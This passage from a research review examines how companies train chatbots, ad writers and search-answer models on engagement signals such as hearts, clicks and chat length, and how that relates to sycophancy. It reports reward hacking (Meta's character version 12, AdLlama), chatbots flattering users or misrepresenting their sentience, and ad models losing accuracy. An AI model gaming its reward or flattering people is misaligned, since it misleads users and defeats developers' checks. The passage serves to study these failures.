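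This work uses data from a chat product, but its reward depends on whether an answer meets a request, so it has no engagement objective. It could still encourage sycophancy if a user is known to prefer agreement, and the tests of personalization, instruction-following and reasoning would not detect that. The experiments also did not use Meta AI's own traffic.

### Did hearts shape later versions of Meta AI?

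Meta's A/B test tried models trained on heart reactions with real users, but Han and colleagues don't say whether Meta kept any of them afterwards. Meta did continue the approach in its character chatbots. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes models of user behaviour there as secondary to a reward model trained on preferences, because the behavioural signals are noisy.

Less is documented about the main assistant. Meta has since replaced Llama in Meta AI with a family of models called Muse Spark. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which copies of the model reviewed samples of its training data, including answers from reinforcement learning and the rewards they had earned. The copies flagged cases where careful answers seemed to score below more fluent or compliant ones. One would expect this fault from training on user reactions, but paid raters can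 produce it too, and Meta does not say in its account of the exercise where the rewards came from. Meta also plans to have copies of the model comment each night on about a thousand real conversations to find problems. Developers receive summaries of those comments.

Muse Spark 1.1 doesn't stand out for flattery. It scored 49.2 on Meta's internal sycophancy test, where lower appears to be better, against 32.4 for Claude Opus 4.8, 45.5 for GPT-5.5 and 65.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a separate automated audit, it did not differ significantly from the Claude and GPT models. Such scores can't show what a model was trained on, and one trained on heart reactions might still score well, since the heart experiment mainly changed tone.

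Meta's commercial interest in longer chats may have grown since then. Fortune (2025) reported on a plan to make AI chats part of Meta's core advertising business, and quoted a critic who feared this would strengthen the incentive to keep users talking. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced a still more capable series in October 2026. If Meta published a list of its reward models' training data, as Kuaishou has done, outsiders could see whether the data still includes heart reactions.

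## Production tests in companion chatbots: Meta's AI characters and Chai

Companion chatbots play a role, such as a friend, a mentor or a fictional character, and people use them mainly for company and entertainment. The companies that run them say openly that they want to keep people chatting, so there is no need to infer an engagement objective. Their tests on live users help show which signals lengthen chats or bring people back, and what else changes when a company trains for those signals.

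### Chai's reward model

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe one of the first such tests, on the companion app Chai. They thought annotators would find it hard to judge how engaging a reply was, so they took their labels from users' behaviour. One label marked a reply as good if the user kept talking after it, and another if the user did not press the button that asks for a different reply. They trained a small reward model to predict these labels. For each message, a chatbot based on the open model GPT-J wrote four replies, and the software sent the one with the highest score, without any change to the chatbot's weights.

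Chai's headline results are conversations up to 70% longer and retention more than 30% higher, but these come from different tests. Chai measures retention on the thirtieth day after a user's first conversation. The month-long test compared three reward models with no reward model at all:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Day-30 retention |
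|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which people can prolong a session on impulse but decide whether to come back through considered judgement. A reward model that predicted both events raised retention by 5.6 points more than one that predicted retries alone. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the extra gain could be due to chance. Most of the benefit seems to have come from avoiding replies that people rejected, and rejection is closer to a judgement of quality than to a measure of time spent.

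On its blog, Chai Research calls retention its "north star" metric but uses conversation length as an approximation that is easier to measure. If it had chosen among the three reward models by length alone, it would have picked the one with the lowest retention. Length also depends on factors other than what replies say. When Irvine and colleagues added a one-second delay to replies, conversations became 3% shorter.

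According to Latent Space, a technology newsletter and podcast, Chai later cut its testing cycle from three or four weeks to three or four hours, and deploys more than 100 models a week. Day-30 retention can't be measured in four hours, so the temptation to rely on quick measures has probably grown.

The reward model also worked with a chatbot called Pygmalion, a differently fine-tuned version of GPT-J. Conversations with Pygmalion were 16% longer than with Chai's own chatbot, and 54% longer once the reward model chose its replies. The reward model's effect was therefore not specific to one chatbot, though the app and its users were the same. Each tenfold increase in the reward model's data, up to 24 million logged replies, added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. Companies with more users can therefore build stronger reward models of this kind. Irvine and colleagues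 did not measure accuracy or flattery, or examine how the chosen replies differed from the rest.

### Meta's training cycle

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions of the language model behind these characters, all built on Llama 3.1. Seven preceded the public launch in July 2024, and Meta deployed the other eight between August 2024 and spring 2025.

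Meta's stated goal is higher engagement, but it can't train on engagement directly. A week's activity across a large group of users gives no indication of how to change the wording of a single reply. Meta therefore uses reward models as stand-ins, in a cycle that repeats with each version:

1. Software samples recent conversations, after filtering them for privacy and safety and removing near-duplicates. No character may supply more than 3% of the sample.
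2. Trained annotators read a character's description and a conversation, then rank alternative replies by how engaging they are. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases.
3. Meta fits reward models to these rankings with the Bradley-Terry formula. It leaves out some pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the models don't learn to count either.
4. The chatbot learns to imitate high-scoring replies to real users' messages. It then trains briefly on preference pairs, mainly to fix problems of safety and style, and finally goes through reinforcement learning against the reward model.
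5. Meta checks the candidate with automatic tests, then runs an A/B test on live users for a week.

The annotators' rankings supplied the main reward. Meta also trained models to predict five user reactions: continuing the chat within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs up, a thumbs down and written feedback. It used only the predictions for continuing the chat and a thumbs up, as extra scores for choosing which replies the chatbot should imitate.

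This is a clear case of the goal route, and it shows that a company can pursue engagement without relying mainly on behavioural records. Paid annotators provide the preference pairs, but Meta asks them which reply is more engaging rather than which is more accurate or useful.

Annotators often disagree about this. When three of them judged the same pairs, reward models matched a randomly chosen annotator about 60% of the time. On pairs where all three agreed, the models matched them 71% to 73% of the time, up from 67% before training on these judgements.

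The reward models also went out of date quickly. One that Meta trained on data up to late September 2024 correctly ranked 73% of the pairs in its newest batch, but only 57% of those in the October batch. On pairs from annotators' own live chats with the characters, its accuracy dropped from 61% to 50%, no better than guessing. So Meta must keep collecting conversations and rankings for the method to work.

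### What the A/B tests found

Meta's two measures are breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days in the test week on which a user engaged with the characters. Depth is the average amount of engagement per user, counting only people who engaged at all. Meta doesn't define this amount exactly, but its appendix gives a user's total "sends" as an example, which presumably means messages. For *n* users over seven days,

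$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_i}{7}, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\text{number of users with } S_i > 0}$$

where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the number of days on which user *i* was active and *S<sub>i</sub>* is that user's total engagement.

Suppose four users are active on 7, 4, 3 and 0 days in a week and send 120, 40, 20 and 0 messages. Breadth is 14/28, or 50%, and depth is 180/3, or 60 messages per active user. If a new version drives away the third user and changes nothing else, breadth falls to 39% but depth rises to 80, even though nobody has sent more messages. A gain in depth is therefore hard to interpret without knowing breadth.

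The table gives the results for the eight versions that followed the launch. The win rate is how often the reward model rates a new version's reply above the previous version's for the same prompt. Meta calculates it separately for prompts from ordinary users and for those from internal testing.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
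| 8 (August 2024) | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 (September) | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 (September) | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 (October) | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 (November) | +0.1% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 (January 2025) | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 (February) | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
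| 15 (March) | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

The largest improvements were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, from different versions. Meta counts seven of the eight versions as improving on both measures, but its appendix shows only six, because version 8's breadth fell slightly. Only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 improved on both by more than the margin of error.

Some of the gains had little to do with the reward model. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, and Meta credits this feature with a 1.7% rise in breadth, that version's entire gain. In version 10 the chatbot began to send pictures unprompted, which Meta calls the main driver of engagement at that stage. Meta compared each version with the one then in production. If version 13's record was measured against the weak version 12, the gain over version 11 was about 16%.

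If every change had lasted and built on the one before, the eight together would have raised breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74%. One-week tests can't establish that the effects lasted and compounded, since people may chat more with a new version at first because it is new.

No version clearly shows longer sessions with fewer visits, the warning sign from Kleinberg and colleagues' model. That is mildly reassuring, but a week gives people little time to regret how much they chat and then stop visiting.

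Meta also ran A/B tests on parts of the training method. Reinforcement learning on prompts from conversations with the newest version, instead of older ones, raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. This result, like the ageing of the reward models, suggests that a company with a busy live product has an advantage in training for engagement. In another test, Meta replaced a form of direct preference optimization, which trains on preference pairs, with GRPO, which uses the scores of all the replies the policy writes to a prompt. Breadth rose by 1.5%.

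Meta never compared training for engagement with training the same model for something else, such as helpfulness. The tests show that the cycle raised engagement, but not how the characters would have talked under a different objective. The heart-reaction experiment on Meta AI is better evidence of how the objective affects the way a model talks, because the versions differed only in the weight on hearts.

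### Why version 12 failed

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user prompts, 70.7%, and the worst result with actual users. This looks like reward hacking. Meta concludes that reinforcement learning had led the policy to produce kinds of text that the reward model scored unreliably. On internal prompts, the reward model scored the older version higher, which could have been a warning.

The 2.9% fall in depth barely exceeds its margin of error. Even if none of the eight versions had made any difference, there would be roughly a one in three chance that at least one of the sixteen results would look significantly negative. Meta's reading is still plausible, given the low win rate on internal prompts and the large gains in depth immediately before and after.

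Meta then adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%, and says versions 13 to 15 followed it. But version 14 reached 68.1% on user prompts and had the best breadth result of any version, and version 11 had done well at 66.5%. The gap in win rate between the two kinds of prompt may be a better warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12, compared with 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. Any exact threshold is a guess, because there was only one failure to learn from.

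Meta also links the failure to heavy use of emojis, citing a 238.5% change in the share of replies containing them. That percentage matches a different row in its appendix, the share of replies with lists, which rose from 3.9% to 13.2%. In the same appendix, the share of replies with emojis fell from 20.2% for version 10 to 16.7% for version 12. Emojis may have contributed to the failure, but these figures are not evidence that they did.

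Meta's safeguards detect when the reward score stops predicting engagement. They would not detect a version that raised engagement by flattering people or making them dependent, because both the score and the A/B results would rise and Meta would count the version as a success.

### Why Meta kept reactions out of reinforcement learning

Meta found that the models of user behaviour were easy to exploit, for four reasons.

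Feedback often comes late. Users seldom give a chatbot's clarifying question a thumbs up, but they may give one to the answer that follows. A reward model trained on these ratings therefore learns to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. If only the latest reply is rewarded, a question gets no credit even when it made the answer good.

Reactions also cluster at the end of conversations, when phrases like "have a good night" are common. The version of Meta AI with the largest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye at the wrong moment for a similar reason. Meta says this bias reproduces the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. A polite farewell isn't sycophantic in itself, since it doesn't endorse anything the user has said, but a reward model that learns from these moments may also learn to score praise highly.

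The rate of positive reactions varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. If users gave a thumbs up to 5% of replies in romantic chats and 1% of replies to requests for pictures, a model could predict thumbs fairly well just by recognizing the kind of conversation, without learning what makes a reply good. In an ambiguous chat, it could then give a higher score to the reply that turns the conversation towards romance.

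Finally, the earlier conversation can influence the prediction too much, so the model learns to detect a happy user instead of a good reply.

In ImplicitRM's terms, the late feedback and the reactions at endings are selection bias, because users are more likely to react to some kinds of reply than others. The other two problems arise because the conversation, not just the reply, predicts the reaction. Comparing replies to the same message would remove much of this effect, but users normally see only one reply at a time.

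Meta gives these biases and the failure of version 12 as its reasons for using behavioural signals only to choose which replies the chatbot learns to imitate. It doesn't say whether version 12 was trained on those signals. The signals still influence the chatbot, but less strongly, because imitation doesn't keep pushing it towards whatever the reward model overrates.

This made the training signal less noisy without changing its target. In a small study, Meta found that predictions of whether users would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs up agreed closely with the annotators' reward model about which versions were better. Meta still judges versions by breadth and depth, whichever signals it uses in training.

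Correcting the reward model does not always solve the problem either. In one experiment, Meta removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so that emojis could not affect the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Meta attributes this to the policy copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Platform records can therefore shape a chatbot through the prompts it trains on, even if the habit has no effect on the reward score. A list of preference pairs would not reveal this form of the data route.

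### Side effects

Meta tested its characters' model on standard benchmarks, including MATH (competition mathematics), MBPP (short programming tasks), MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (difficult science questions).

| Benchmark | Llama baseline | Version 2 (March 2024) | Version 7 (July 2024) | Version 14 (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.0 | 35.4 | 50.5 | 58.7 |
| MBPP | 86.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 | 55.8 |
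| MMLU | 83.6 | 72.3 | 79.5 | 84.5 |
| GPQA | 46.7 | 26.5 | 39.3 | 44.2 |

Version 7 scored well below the Llama baseline in mathematics and programming. Engagement training does not easily explain this, because version 7 predates the public launch and the large-scale use of live traffic. Version 2 was even weaker on all four tests. After the launch, when Meta was training on users' conversations, scores for mathematics and science rose and the general knowledge score passed the baseline, but the score on MBPP, a programming test, fell by another 11 points. The score on HumanEval, another programming test, barely changed, falling from 77.4 to 76.2.

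Training a general model for casual chat can weaken unrelated skills whatever the reward, and Meta mixed some of Llama's original training data back in to limit this. Without a version trained for another kind of conversation to compare against, the scores don't show how much of any loss came from pursuing engagement and how much came from specializing.

The share of replies with positive sentiment also rose, from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, and the share with a preachy tone fell from 27% in version 3 to 19% in version 6. The appendix gives no later figures for either measure. The fall in preachy tone came before the launch, when Meta relied mainly on annotators and internal testers. Positive sentiment had reached 56% in version 7, so about half of its rise also came before the launch, and the rest came with version 8, the first version after it. Many users would welcome less lecturing.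 The rise in positive sentiment is harder to judge because it could include both needed encouragement and approval of bad ideas, and Meta did not test for sycophancy.

Other changes look like improvements. In mildly adversarial test chats, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Needless refusals on user prompts fell from 49% in version 9 to 20% in version 15. Replies also became shorter, from an average of 68 tokens in version 8 to 45 in version 15, although reward models often encourage padding. The engagement objective may still have contributed to this, since brief replies may suit a phone screen and draw more messages from the user.

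*CharacterFlywheel* contains no evidence that Meta has used the characters' reward models or conversations to train its general assistant. The documented influence is in the other direction, from Llama's general training data to the characters. Researchers can also bring methods to new employers, and three of the paper's authors later moved to OpenAI or xAI.

### MiniMax and Character.AI

The Chinese company MiniMax runs the companion apps Talkie and Xingye. MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* describes how the company trained a role-play model for them. Annotators stand in for ordinary users on the apps, while MiniMax records how long their sessions last, how many messages they exchange, and which replies they like, dislike or regenerate.

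In MiniMax's experience, training on the raw records pushes models towards "controversial or 'clickbait' content" or towards bland, average replies. Pang and colleagues had found signs of this with BlenderBot, which became more controversial when software picked replies likely to get any response from the user. MiniMax now adjusts the records for differences in annotators' habits and the time of day. It also discards replies that held people's attention but fail a quality check, such as garbled text that happens to be funny. It stops reinforcement learning when the variety of replies drops sharply. Models often overfit by the second pass through the data.

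MiniMax found that session duration predicted satisfaction well and the number of messages predicted it less well. This seems to conflict with Chai's results, where the label that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, but Chai measured length in messages rather than minutes, and MiniMax does not explain how it measured satisfaction. MiniMax's annotators were also chatting as part of their job, so they had less reason than ordinary users to continue out of impulse or loneliness, and their long sessions may be a better sign of quality.

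The engagement objective also affects MiniMax's quality tests, which penalize replies without a "hook" that invites the user to respond. MiniMax doesn't publish A/B results for the model, but it describes a weakness of such tests. Long-standing users often rejected a new model because a familiar character sounded different, even when MiniMax considered the model better. Short tests can therefore understate an improvement as well as overstate one.

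Less is known about Character.AI, one of the best-known companion apps. *Character.AI Enhances Engagement with New Open-Source Models* (Pinkston, 2025) summarizes a company blog post about testing new models on its users. Time spent rose by 22%, the number of sessions by 13%, and retention among lightly engaged users by 14%. If the first two figures cover the same people, the average session became about 8% longer, and more of the extra time came from additional sessions than from longer ones. Users also rated 60% more messages as positive.

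The summary mentions reinforcement learning and community feedback but does not describe a reward model. *Character.AI's Kaiju* (Ellis, 2025) reports that the company's in-house models also went through reinforcement learning based on user feedback, as part of their safety and alignment training. Neither account specifies which feedback counted or how much weight it had. They document an interest in engagement and some success in raising it, but not whether a reward model was responsible.

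### Longer chats and well-being

None of these accounts includes a measure of users' well-being, and outside research suggests that chat length can be a poor proxy for it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience also tended to precede longer conversations.

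A reward model that predicts whether the user will continue could learn to favour both kinds of message even if they don't cause people to stay, because a correlation is enough for prediction. The logs don't show that the messages had this effect, since someone who wants a romance may chat for longer anyway. Many of the participants were very heavy users. Meta had noticed that reactions varied between romantic role-play and other uses.

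Research on the effects of AI companionship is mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of AI companions to lower well-being, through less contact with other people. Among the 439 participants who completed the follow-up survey, those who had used chatbots more intensely at the start later relied on them more for companionship and confided in them more. Participants chose how much to chat, so some may have turned to a chatbot because they were already becoming isolated.

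*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) avoids that problem by randomly assigning people to chat with a companion or play word games each day. Of the 65 people in each group who answered the follow-up survey, 14 kept using the chatbot after the study ended and 40 kept playing the word games, so the chatbot was less habit-forming than the games. However, people who seek out a companion may respond differently from people assigned one, and the study did not compare the companion with a chatbot trained for a different objective.

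## Production tests in advertising and search answers

Advertising platforms show the same ad text to thousands of people and count how many click. Meta has used those counts to train a language model that writes ads. Xiaohongshu keeps similar records of how people use its search page, but it trained the model that writes its search answers on experts' standards and used behaviour only to test the result.

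### How Meta trained AdLlama

A business placing an ad on Facebook can ask Meta's software to suggest other wordings, then run up to five versions. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained AdLlama, the model that writes these suggestions, on the past performance of ads.

The data came from an older tool that let advertisers enter several of their own texts for one ad. Meta's team paired texts that had run with the same image, title and targeting, and marked the text with the higher click rate (clicks divided by views) in each pair as better. They kept English texts with at least 2,000 views each, which gave about 7 million preference pairs.

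They fitted a reward model to the pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. On new pairs it picked the text with more clicks 57% of the time. Another version, which predicted each text's click rate separately, was worse at telling similar texts apart. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had already learned to imitate good ads. Reinforcement learning then maximized the average of

$$r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \times \text{KL penalty} \;-\; \alpha \times \text{length}(y)$$

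where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the new ad text and *r* is the reward model's score. The team added the last term because the policy tended to write ads that were too long. Even so, the score kept rising after the ads had started to become repetitive or irrelevant, which is reward hacking. The team used an earlier version of the policy instead. They chose it with the help of a second reward model, trained on different pairs, and a small round of human ratings.

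### Ten weeks of live ads

From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model it was built on. Click rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama (*p* = 0.0296), at roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations (about 19.9 each, compared with 16.8), but not significantly more ads.

Given the standard error, the result is consistent with a gain of anywhere from about 0.7% to 13%. Before the team adjusted for advertisers' past click rates and other characteristics, the two groups' rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a difference of 13%.

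Better writing may not fully explain the rise in clicks. Facebook tends to show the best-performing versions of an ad, so having more versions to choose from could raise clicks even if the average text was no better. The imitation model was also trained without reinforcement learning, so the test doesn't show whether training on clicks worked better than training on paid raters' judgments would have.

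### Why the ad pairs are cleaner than chat reactions

ImplicitRM was designed to handle the problem that when a user doesn't heart a reply, it doesn't show that they disliked it. With ads, Meta knows how many people saw each text, so it can compare click rates instead of guessing what each non-click meant. Both texts in a pair also belong to the same ad, so an attractive photo or a popular product can't explain why one did better. Chat logs seldom allow this kind of comparison.

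The pairs still have two weaknesses. The first is that the worse text can get more clicks by chance. If people click on one text 3.0% of the time and on another 3.2% of the time, and each gets 2,000 views, the better text will come out ahead only about 64% of the time. Many labels near the minimum number of views must therefore be wrong, which may partly explain the reward model's 57% accuracy.

The other weakness is that Facebook doesn't choose at random who sees each text. According to MarTech's *Responsive ads come to Facebook with Multiple Text Optimization*, the tool that supplied the pairs serves whichever combination is predicted to do best. If the tool shows one text mostly to people who click on a lot of ads, that text can get more clicks without being better written.

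Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured this effect in 181,890 of Meta's A/B tests for advertisers. They compared the audiences for each version on dozens of characteristics, and 22% of the differences were larger than a fifth of a standard deviation. In tests that compared people eligible to see an ad with a randomly chosen group who could not see it, 0.16% of the differences were that large. The A/B tests compared whole campaigns, so pairs that share an image and targeting may be less distorted. Jiang and colleagues don't report checking this.

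Alibaba avoided the second weakness by showing competing product titles with equal probability. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, also ran two copies of their experiment at the same time. They gave pairs with the same winner in both runs twice the weight of the others, then adjusted the weights for the size of the gain. Chance was still a problem, as models trained on items with at most 100 views picked the better title 52% of the time, compared with 58% for items with more than 500. Titles from the model trained on the weighted pairs drew 1.11% more clicks than human-written ones across the whole platform.

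### What a click leaves out

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that click rate is a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a reliable signal for each text. Click rate also doesn't measure whether the ad was true or whether buyers later regretted their purchase. An ad that promises free delivery may attract clicks whether or not delivery is free.

The team did not measure truthfulness, and accuracy is not among the limitations they list, which include creativity, obedience to the advertiser's instructions and the variety of ads on the platform. They knew that invented details were a risk, because they mention that the AI-written examples used to train the imitation model had higher rates of hallucination than the human-written ones. Researchers have examined in simulations, but not on Facebook, whether competing for an audience makes models less honest.

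Meta leaves advertisers to check the text its AI tools suggest. Its *Ads and Commerce* documentation does not guarantee that the text is accurate, and The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools* quotes a spokesperson as saying that advertisers are responsible for reviewing it. Advertisers know their products, so they can spot a false claim more easily than most chatbot users could, but they also profit if an exaggerated claim increases sales.

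Baidu, the Chinese search company, has published better evidence of what can happen to quality. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write search ads and added its rewards one at a time. One reward was the predicted chance that someone who sees the ad will click and then convert, for example by buying. Semantic quality covers correctness, relevance and avoiding risky claims.

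| Rewards used in training | Predicted conversion rate | Variety | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128% | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Plus predicted conversions | 0.450% | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Plus variety | 0.320% | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Plus semantic quality | 0.184% | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Same rewards, with some penalties applied to individual words | 0.203% | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Adding the conversion reward more than tripled predicted conversions, but semantic quality fell by a quarter. When Baidu also rewarded quality directly, quality recovered and predicted conversions fell by more than half. Some of the lost conversions may not have occurred with real users anyway, since Baidu reports live results only for the complete system, which raised conversions by 9.19% over an older production model. The quality score also combines several faults, so the drop could reflect irrelevant ads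 more than false ones. Still, this is fairly direct evidence for the goal route within a single task, because a model trained to change users' behaviour got worse at something its reward did not measure.

### Xiaohongshu's search answers

Xiaohongshu's app answers some searches with a written summary of users' posts and web pages. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes SearchLLM, the model that writes these summaries. In its reward, simple rules check format and length, and another language model, DeepSeek-R1, judges everything else. Despite the paper's title, the reward does not use searchers' clicks or reading times.

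Xiaohongshu had experts calibrate these judgements. One group scored answers without seeing the AI judge's reasoning, while another saw the reasoning and the evidence the judge cited. Senior experts settled disagreements between the groups. The first group's scores were meant to reveal cases where a plausible explanation from the judge might have swayed the second group.

The criteria fall into two layers. Nine of them are minimum standards, such as making no unsupported claims, not contradicting earlier answers and declining to answer when the evidence is missing. The others cover how useful the answer is, including whether it addresses the question, puts the main point first and avoids repetition. Wu and colleagues combine the two by multiplication:

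$$R = B \times U, \qquad B = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{s_i + 0.01}{1.01}\right)^{1/m}$$

*U* is a weighted average of the usefulness scores, each *s* is a score from 0 to 1 on one of the *m* minimum standards, and *B* is close to their geometric mean. A low *B* shrinks the whole reward, so the policy gains less from a useful answer if that answer is unreliable. Meta's heart experiment did not have this safeguard.

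Wu and colleagues call the minimum standards hard constraints, but the formula only reduces the reward of an answer that fails one. If all nine criteria count separately, an answer that completely fails only one keeps about 60% of its reward. With a usefulness score of 0.9, it would earn 0.54, more than an answer that passes all nine but has a usefulness score of 0.5. Failing two would leave 36%. The paper also lists safety among the minimum standards, but none of the nine criteria specifically concerns dangerous requests.

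Multiplying the scores still worked better than adding them. On the company's own scale, the score for avoiding hallucination was 0.984 with multiplication and 0.971 with a weighted sum, and the score for handling evidence was 0.709 with multiplication and 0.586 with a weighted sum. These figures are less convincing because the same judges had supplied the training reward, but human experts also preferred the model's answers in blind comparisons on 1,000 searches.

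### Engagement as a reward and as a test

Xiaohongshu used behaviour in the live test, where each version received 10% of traffic. The company tracked four measures:

- **Valid consumption:** the share of sessions in which someone spends more than five seconds on the answer.
- **Skips:** the share in which someone scrolls past in under 1.5 seconds.
- **Repeated searches:** how often people reword their search straight after seeing the answer.
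- **Bad cases:** the share of answers with serious faults, estimated from a daily human audit.

SearchLLM raised valid consumption by 1.03% and cut repeated searches by 2.81% compared with the production model, which was trained only by imitation. Skips also fell, and bad cases stayed rare. The gains are small; for example, if 60% of sessions had passed the five-second mark before, about 60.6% would pass it now.

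These measures give little reason to pad answers, because a minute of reading counts the same as six seconds. But they can miss errors. In one published example, a user asks about bumps on a succulent's leaves. The older model attributes them to bacteria and suggests an antibiotic, while SearchLLM correctly identifies a fungus. The user would probably spend more than five seconds on either answer and might not search again after the wrong one. The audit and the training reward can catch this kind of mistake, which reading time does not reveal.

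A Microsoft study found that clicks can be a misleading measure of whether a search succeeded. For *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) asked trained judges to review a sample of recorded search sessions that deliberately over-represented difficult ones. The judges found that 53.2% of searches that ended without a click had succeeded, often because the answer was already on the page, while 6.5% of those with a click had failed. In one live experiment, a new ranking model increased clicks but successful searches without a click declined, so measuring clicks alone would have made the model look like an improvement.

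The systems differ in where behaviour enters:

| System | Reward during training | Live measures |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's AdLlama | Predicted click performance | Clicks, ad variations created |
| Baidu's ad writer | Predicted conversions, variety and quality | Conversions |
| Xiaohongshu's SearchLLM | Rules and expert-calibrated AI judgements | Reading time, skips, repeated searches, audited faults |

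Taobao's search suggestions go further than AdLlama. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a policy that Taobao updates daily using click-based rewards, so it can keep following whatever currently attracts clicks. If a company uses behaviour only to test its models, that behaviour can't push each new sentence towards more clicks, but it can still influence which version the company keeps, so the choice of measure matters a lot. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) counts a 0.52% rise in time spent, a 1.85% rise in daily users and fewer changed queries as successes for Baidu's AI search. Selecting mainly for time spent could lead to slower answers, whereas selecting for fewer repeated searches favours answers that settle the question.

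Engagement has some role in Xiaohongshu's design. Wu and colleagues write that the usefulness layer "specifically targets increasing user engagement", although experts define what counts as useful. The company also drew its 500,000 training searches from its own logs and deliberately included searches that had led to complaints. This is a mild form of the data route, because user behaviour influences which searches the model is trained on but not which answers earn a reward.

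### How far the method generalizes

Jiang and colleagues call their method "promising and generalizable" and suggest using it for marketing emails, customer support, teaching materials and public health campaigns. The results from Alibaba and Baidu make this plausible for other short, persuasive texts. Customer support is harder because an agent normally writes a reply once, for one customer, whereas Meta could compare click rates for ads that thousands of people saw. The developer would have to predict individual reactions, and those predictions would have many of the biases found in the heart data. Some of the suggested measures would also be easy to game; for example, a chatbot could raise its resolution rate by making it tedious to reopen a case.

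Wu and colleagues claim that SearchLLM generalizes too, because it did well in subject areas left out of training. They give no separate figures for those areas, and the test still involved search answers on the same app.

Neither team tested whether its reward model's preferences would carry over to a general assistant. The documented borrowing is from chat models to platforms, since AdLlama began as a Llama chat model and SearchLLM as a Qwen one. Meta could test for transfer by having AdLlama's reward model rank ordinary chatbot answers, such as two replies to a medical question, and checking whether the reply that sounds more like an ad ranks higher. It could then train an assistant on those rankings and check its answers for accuracy.

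## Controlled experiments: what approval measures and what models learn from it

The live tests show that companies can train models for hearts, clicks and longer chats, but hardly any of the tests measured flattery or honesty. Laboratory experiments can measure both, because the researchers decide what people read and what earns the reward. They are less realistic, because in most of the training experiments the "users" are language models, and the researchers put some of the flaws in the data deliberately.

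### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the source of sycophancy in the judgements used to train assistants. Most of the team worked at Anthropic. They took 15,000 preference pairs from the company's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare the two answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices:

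$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \text{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here φ<sub>i</sub> is +1 if answer A has more of feature *i*, −1 if B has more and 0 if they have the same amount, and α<sub>i</sub> is the weight of that feature. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest features, but raters also rewarded truthfulness.

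The team then wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and compared answers that agreed with answers that corrected it. The reward model for Claude 2 scored agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored agreement higher 45% of the time. Each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so these figures are close to a worst case. Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably on hard misconceptions. The raters could not look anything up, but they did not hold the mistaken belief themselves, so they had less reason than a real user to favour agreement.

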